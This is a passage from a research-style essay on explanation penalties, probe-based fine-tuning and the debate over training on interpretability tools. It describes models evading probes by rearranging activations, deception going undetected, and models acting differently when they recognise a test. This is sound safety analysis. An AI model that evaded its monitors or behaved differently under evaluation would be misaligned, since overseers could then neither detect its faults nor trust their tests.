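Averaging has helped less. In the comparison by Ghitu and colleagues, a SmoothGrad penalty did little better than a plain gradient penalty. Combining several separate measurements might work better, and the closest evidence comes from work on probes. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) used either one probe or ten to train a small language model to reply less toxically to hostile comments.

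In the first experiment, the probes were used only to choose which of several candidate replies the model should learn to prefer. Toxic replies fell from 23% to 14% with one probe and 15% with ten. Two other probes, kept out of training, could still detect toxicity, with an AUC of 0.94 after training with one probe and 0.99 after training with ten.

The second experiment resembles an explanation penalty more closely, because the researchers added the probe's score to the loss and differentiated through it. Training on toxic text alone raised the share of toxic replies to 38%. Adding the penalty reduced this to 35%, or three fewer replies on 100 test prompts. The probes used in training became slightly less accurate, with AUCs of 0.94 to 0.96 compared with 0.97 without the penalty, while newly trained probes reached 0.96 to 0.97. Wehner and Fritz conclude that a developer who can retrain a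 probe afterwards has little need for ten probes. They ran each condition only once, so the differences between one and ten probes could be noise.

Most attribution methods cannot be retrained because they have no parameters of their own. A developer who has trained on one method can only switch to another. A retrained probe also measures something different from attribution, since it shows that the activations still contain information about toxicity, which a model may or may not use.

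### Using a penalty without trusting its score

A penalty can be worth using even if its score after training doesn't show whether the model still relies on the shortcut. For example, Heo and colleagues used a swap test to show that adding the gradient penalty to adversarial training greatly improved accuracy on decoy digits. The argument from Goodhart's law doesn't count against that result, because it concerns only what a developer may conclude from the penalty's score.

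Training on the attribution score, though, takes away a diagnostic that might have had some value. The developer could instead train networks without a penalty, discard those with unclean maps and keep the first one that passes. A comment on *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* (2026) makes this comparison for AI companies that look for misaligned models. In the invented example, discarding networks gives an 82% chance that the one kept ignores the patch, and takes fewer than two attempts on average. For a clean map to be as reassuring after training on the score, the penalty would have to cut the share of networks that rely on the patch from 50% to about 21%.

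But discarding works only if ordinary training produces enough networks that ignore the patch. If 99% of networks rely on it, as might happen when the shortcut is easy to learn and the lesions are hard, then only 4% of the networks with clean maps ignore it. The developer then needs a method that changes what networks learn, and a penalty is one candidate.

*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique?* (2025) suggests preserving some of the evidence by running the evaluations on a version of the model saved before it was trained on the measurement. It also recommends training on the measurement only once, because repeated rounds would let undetected faults accumulate. For a shortcut, the earlier version's map can help a developer decide whether the patches need a penalty, but it can't show whether the penalty then worked.

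### The debate over training on a model's internals

AI safety researchers have been arguing about the same problem in language models, where they fear that training will produce a model whose deception no tool can detect. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability". In 2025 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability techniques "The Most Forbidden Technique". He argued that developers should train only on a model's final output, because they need the techniques to detect misbehavior. Steven Byrnes, who quotes both in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), thinks they are right about the straightforward version of such training for language models.

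Scott Alexander describes the mechanism in *The Story So Far* (2026). If developers find and penalise the pattern of activations that represents "cat", but thinking about cats still helps the model predict text, training can avoid the penalty and keep the concept by storing it in a different pattern. Experiments with language models have found this kind of evasion under some training methods but not others.

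The dispute sharpened in February 2026, when Goodfire announced that it wanted to guide training with interpretability tools. In *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* (2026), Satya Benson repeated the argument that optimising on a technique eventually degrades it, and asked whether the company was managing the risk properly. Nanda replied to such criticism that all training optimises some proxy for what developers want, and that nobody has yet shown why it should be acceptable to train on behaviour but not on internals. He added that interpretability may not be reliable enough for a final test anyway. He is more worried about repeatedly retraining a probe during training, which could leave a model with representations that no probe can read.

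One reader objected that a developer who trains on behaviour can still check the model's written reasoning and then its activations, but one who trains on activations has nothing further back to check. Nanda answered that "internals" covers many tools, and that some may keep working when others fail. McGrath similarly plans to train with tools that use little compute and test with slower, more thorough ones. He concedes that tools based on the same assumptions about how models store information are not fully independent, and that naively training through a probe teaches the model to fool it.

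Much of the disagreement disappears once the training method is specified. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* describes 32 attempts at a task, where an accurate probe flags 16 as cheating. Nearly all of the other 16 are honest, so rewarding them mostly reinforces honesty. If training instead differentiates through the probe, the easiest change is to shift the activations slightly to evade it, and the cheating stays. Byrnes goes further by proposing to separate a system's beliefs from its desires, so that a reward based on reading the beliefs could update only the desires. He admits that if an undetected deceptive plan occurred by chance, such a reward could still reinforce it.

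Explanation penalties differentiate through the measurement, which is the form of training on a measurement that its defenders are least willing to defend. They are still less worrying than probes as training targets, for two reasons. First, a model can evade a probe by rearranging its activations without changing any output, but the input gradient depends only on how outputs vary with inputs, so a network cannot lower it without changing its outputs on at least some inputs. Second, the developer loses less if the measurement becomes unreliable, because a developer worried about reliance on a coloured patch can test for it directly by pasting one next to a melanoma in an image. A developer worried about deception may not trust any behavioural test, since the model could act differently when it recognises the test.

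### Testing a network after training with a penalty

An attribution map adds little evidence once a network has passed a behavioural test that was not used in training. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 90% of networks that ignore the patch and 10% of those that rely on it pass a swap test. If a network is equally likely to be either kind, passing the test raises the chance that it ignores the patch from 50% to 90%. A clean map after training on the score raises that chance only to 91%, assuming the two results are independent within each group.

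The evidence from earlier experiments supports several more specific rules:

- Keep at least one behavioural test out of both training and model selection. Choosing the penalty weight or the stopping point by accuracy on a shifted set turns that accuracy into a target too, so the final figure should come from a second shifted set. The same applies to networks trained on altered images. If training filled the marked area with noise, the test should put something else there, such as patches from other photographs.
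- Compare attribution methods that work differently from the one in the loss. After a gradient penalty, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients are poor checks because they tend to improve along with the plain gradient. Occlusion is better, since it records what happens when part of the image disappears. A disagreement calls for more tests and doesn't settle the matter, because LIME still highlighted the decoy squares after accuracy had recovered.
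- Include swapped inputs in both directions, with patches added to malignant lesions and removed from benign ones, because either test alone can miss reliance.
- Train one control with random masks of the same size and another with no masks, since random importance scores did as well overall as human ones in visual question answering.
- Report accuracy with the shortcut present, absent and reversed, and give each class separately. A network that has become equally bad at everything will also show no gap between these conditions, so the gap alone is not enough.

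Dembinsky and colleagues add that a study should state which property it is trying to improve. The objective that ranked best could change when they chose the penalty weight by reliance, plausibility or fidelity instead of accuracy on shifted data.
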